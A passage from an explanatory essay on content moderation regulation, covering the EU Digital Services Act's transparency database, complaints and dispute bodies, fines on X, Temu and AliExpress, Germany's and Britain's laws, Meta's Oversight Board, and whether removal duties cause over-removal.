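Brandes examined 25 of these statements, one from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Twitch. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the database has a field for it. On a stricter reading, 24 lacked such an explanation. Most of the 18 restated the rule or its category, described the process, or named no rule. In the best statement, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension didn't use. At the other extreme, one platform filled the required field for the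 facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it had copied the date of its decision into the field for the date of the content so that it could upload the statement.

A bad statement about the loan post might read "Hateful conduct: this content violates our standards". A useful one would give the author something specific to dispute by explaining that the platform read "someone who can be deported" as a reference to national origin and treated the question as a call to deny people loans.

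The sample is tiny, and 23 of the 25 statements come from a single day. A language model coded them and Brandes checked the coding. The statements sent to users may contain more than the public copies. Users must be told how to appeal, but the public database has no field for this, and none of the entries mentioned how to appeal.

Larger studies have found similar problems. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), the most complete study of social media entries found that platforms formally complied but left out many optional details, and that their entries conflicted with their own transparency reports. For example, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* notes that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Meta may have defined the term differently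 in each. Either way, anyone using only the database would have concluded that a person took part in every decision. This comparison predates a July 2025 change to the database's format, so Meta's entries may have changed since.

The reporting format may be part of the problem. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with the rules in platforms' terms and conditions and found that the two often don't correspond. Several categories also overlap, so an employee filing a decision may find that more than one label seems to fit, or may fall back on a catch-all. The study used a language model whose labels agreed only modestly with a single human annotator's, and it didn't examine actual decisions. It therefore can't show how many vague entries come from bad categories and how many from companies that prefer to be vague.

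### Complaints, dispute bodies and flaggers

Article 20 gives users the right to a second decision that is not made solely by software. In the EU, Meta therefore can't legally leave appeals about posts to a language model alone, even though it has promised human decisions only on appeals against the loss of an account.

How much protection human supervision gives depends on what the supervisor does. The law requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints, but doesn't set a minimum time for each. An employee who reviews 200 complaints an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and seldom disagrees with the model's recommendation could arguably satisfy that wording.

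For a long time, making a complaint was hard. In October 2025, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Meta's reporting and complaint systems fell short of the law. On November 30, 2026, it accepted Meta's promises to change them and made those promises binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). They will choose from common categories instead of writing a legal explanation. People who appeal will be able to write in a text box and attach up to three files.

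Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks Meta's rules. This matters to the immigrant who reports the loan post, because Article 16 covers only reports of illegal content.

The Commission opened this case in April 2024 and Meta has four months to make the changes, so the process will have taken nearly three years. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a text box will help much if software handles the complaints too. The article quotes the founder of Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, who has documented more than 700 cases across Europe this year, over 360 of them in EU countries. Account holders told the group that they had mostly failed to get redress under the Act. People who succeeded had less reason to contact the group, so we can't estimate a success rate from these cases. The group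 reasonably asks Meta who will look at the evidence that users attach, and how much of that work software will do.

A user who loses a complaint can take it to a certified out-of-court body, which must charge the user nothing or only a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. But the decision doesn't bind the platform, so it can lose, pay the fees and still leave the post down. The share of decisions that these bodies overturn is also a poor measure of moderation as a whole, because users bring the cases they think they can win, and most people whose posts are removed never take a case to one.

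Trusted flaggers help with the opposite mistake. A group that specialises in antisemitism, for example, can apply to its national regulator for the status. Platforms must then handle its reports first, but the group can't order a removal. The reports about the fake video of the Scottish councillor never reached a reviewer, and priority would have been useful for them if Scotland had been in the EU and the video had been illegal. Priority doesn't help with posts that break a platform's rules but not the law, and it makes reports from ordinary users wait a little longer.

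### Who has paid, and for what

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, 120 million euros, went to X in December 2025. Others have followed:

| Company | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million | Deceptive blue checkmarks and other transparency breaches |
| Temu | €200 million | Poor assessment of the risk of illegal products |
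| AliExpress | €550 million | Failure to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products |

None of these three fines was for leaving hate speech up or for wrongly taking a post down. The fine the Commission imposed on AliExpress in July 2026 was the largest under the Act at the time (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

X responded to its fine by proposing corrective measures, which the Commission approved in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). It also asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) that the US Justice Department applied on September 24 to support X in that case. The Commission said it was ready to defend its decision in court.

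A separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open when Tonneau and colleagues wrote their study. The Commission is also investigating X over Grok, a chatbot that users prompted to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and asks what we can expect in more contested areas if regulators can't enforce the law in this one. Hate speech is more contested because people disagree about what should be removed, as the Oversight Board did over the video of the councillor, while almost nobody defends images of child sexual abuse.

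Meta faces no open EU case about content moderation or complaints. The Commission told Stroebele Romero that closing the complaints case didn't mean it had found Meta fully compliant, and that it could open new cases. On December 3, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little to stop scam advertisements. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it, under the procedure set out in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

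Hate speech may still come up through the risk assessments that the largest platforms must carry out on their services, some of which the Commission has begun to reject as inadequate. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, gives the example of Meta's assessment of risks to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, which the Commission called "incomplete and arbitrary" because the company hadn't adequately considered outside evidence. The Commission could also ask whether Meta has adequately considered outside evidence about its 2025 decision to stop searching for most hate speech, which the company defends mainly with its own prevalence figures. So far the Commission's priorities under this part of the law have been child safety and addictive design.

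### Germany and Britain

Germany's Network Enforcement Act came closest to punishing platforms for what they left up. From 2018, large platforms had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. But the two fines that Tonneau and colleagues cite were for reporting and procedural failures. Facebook was fined 2 million euros for under-reporting the complaints it received, and Telegram was fined 5.125 million euros for lacking reporting channels and a legal representative in Germany. The fines total about 14% of the 50 million euro maximum for a single offence.

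Procedural violations are much easier to prove than failures to remove illegal posts. A regulator can see for itself that a platform has no reporting form. To fine a company over posts it hadn't removed, the German authority was supposed to get a court to confirm first that the posts were illegal, and it also had to show that the failures were systematic. Even trained annotators often disagree about what counts as hate speech, which helps explain why the authority preferred cases about reporting forms.

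Britain's Online Safety Act also regulates systems more than single posts. Platforms must assess the risk that people will use them for illegal content, including content that illegally stirs up racial or religious hatred. They must also have proportionate ways to take such content down quickly once they know of it. Users can complain to the platform, but Ofcom, the regulator, doesn't rule on individual complaints, and the Act provides no equivalent of the EU's dispute bodies. If a platform wrongly removes a post, a user in Britain therefore has fewer ways to challenge the decision than a user in France.

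Meta has gone to the High Court to challenge how Ofcom calculates penalties, which can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The challenge suggests that Meta takes the threat of a penalty seriously.

### What the Oversight Board can do

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions before most of these laws applied. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can ask the Board to review a decision, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and Meta must carry out its decision on the post unless doing so could break the law. This gives the Board more power over a single post than an EU dispute body has.

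The Oversight Board can recommend that Meta change a rule, a threshold or a review process, but Meta can refuse. The Board counts 60% of its recommendations as implemented or in progress. Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Part of the gap is probably because Meta's figure includes recommendations it has only agreed to explore.

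Some recommendations do change what users see. On the Board's advice, Meta now gives people more specific notices when it removes a post after a formal government report. The Board has also begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts, a decision that can harm a user far more than the removal of one post.

The Board can't fine Meta or compel it to hand over a classifier's scores, and Meta funds it through a trust. It is also slow, and most of the people who would ever see the video in the councillor's case had presumably seen it before the Board decided. The Board works best when one post exposes a bad rule that affects millions of others, but it can't correct millions of separate misreadings. Its research on language models is partly an attempt to influence how Meta's systems judge those posts before they do so.

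### Do removal duties cause over-removal?

Critics of laws like Germany's argue that a platform will remove too much if the law punishes it only for what it leaves up. The earlier example with a removal threshold of 80% shows how this could happen. In that example, a wrongful removal had a weight of 4 and a missed hateful post had a weight of 1. If a new law adds an expected penalty of 3 for each missed post, the two mistakes have equal weight and the threshold falls to 50%. The platform then also removes posts scoring between 50% and 80%, and between a fifth and a half of those are harmless.

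France's Constitutional Council accepted this reasoning in June 2020 when it struck down a rule that would have required platforms to remove obviously illegal hate speech within 24 hours of a report. The Council found that the rule would have encouraged platforms to delete reported posts whether or not they were illegal.

Companies also appear to automate removals when a law leaves them little choice. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted more than 27 million items because they broke a country's law, though not Meta's own rules, down from over 35 million in the first half. It attributes the fall to slightly fewer automated blocks in Indonesia, one of a few countries where it says the law obliges it to restrict content automatically at scale. The figures don't show how many of the blocks were mistakes or how many concerned hate speech.

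The best evidence against the argument comes from Germany. Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed hateful German tweets no more often than hateful tweets in languages without a comparable law. If fear of fines had made Twitter delete every doubtful tweet, it should have deleted the clearly hateful ones too. The test is weak because the random sample contained only about 75 hateful German tweets, many of which may have been legal, and the researchers couldn't see whether anyone had complained about them. They also didn't directly test whether Twitter removed lawful German tweets more often.

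A likely explanation for the German result is that Twitter faced little risk of being fined over individual posts. A company that expects fines only for missing forms and incomplete reports will improve its forms and reports. The argument about over-removal would be much stronger if regulators began fining platforms for individual posts. It is also a good reason for the EU's decision to require platforms to explain removals and allow appeals. If complaints and dispute fees raised the cost of a wrongful removal from 4 to 8 in the example, the threshold would go back up from 50% to 67%.

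The public database could help settle the question by showing how much lawful speech platforms remove. A platform that enforces its own rules can use an optional field to state that it doesn't consider the content illegal. Platforms did this in only 5 of the 25 statements that Brandes read.

### Tracing one decision

An outsider who wanted to check the removal of the loan post would need to follow it from the score to the final appeal. Very little of that trail is public:

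| What the outsider needs | Is it public? |
|---|---|
| The post and the conversation around it | Not in the database |
| The rule | Yes, usually |
| Why the post broke the rule | There is a field for it, often without a real answer |
| The model, its version and the score | No |
| The threshold on that day | No, apart from occasional leaks |
| Whether software found the post and whether it made the decision | Yes, as the platform describes it |
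| The reviewer's language, instructions and time spent | No |
| How often the system is wrong about posts like this one | Only broad accuracy figures |
| Whether the author appealed, and the result | Only in totals |

Platforms have reasons not to publish some of this information. Spammers and extremists could use a published threshold to test what they can post without having it removed, and a public copy of every deleted post would defeat the purpose of deleting it. But a company could give the score, the threshold and the model's version in confidence to the body hearing the author's dispute. That body could then tell whether a reviewer had misread the post or the software had removed it at a score where half its decisions were wrong.

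Keeping more records wouldn't prevent people from falsifying them. To test his own format for recording decisions, Brandes rewrote a record so that a split vote appeared unanimous, and the altered record passed every automatic check. Someone could catch the change only by comparing the record with a log that the decision-maker hadn't written. Regulators can demand such logs from the largest platforms, and the Act also lets approved researchers request internal data, but ordinary users can do neither.

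Posts that stay up leave even less of a record, because a platform must give a statement of reasons only when it restricts something. If the loan post stays in the review queue and no one acts on it, the public database will have no entry for it.
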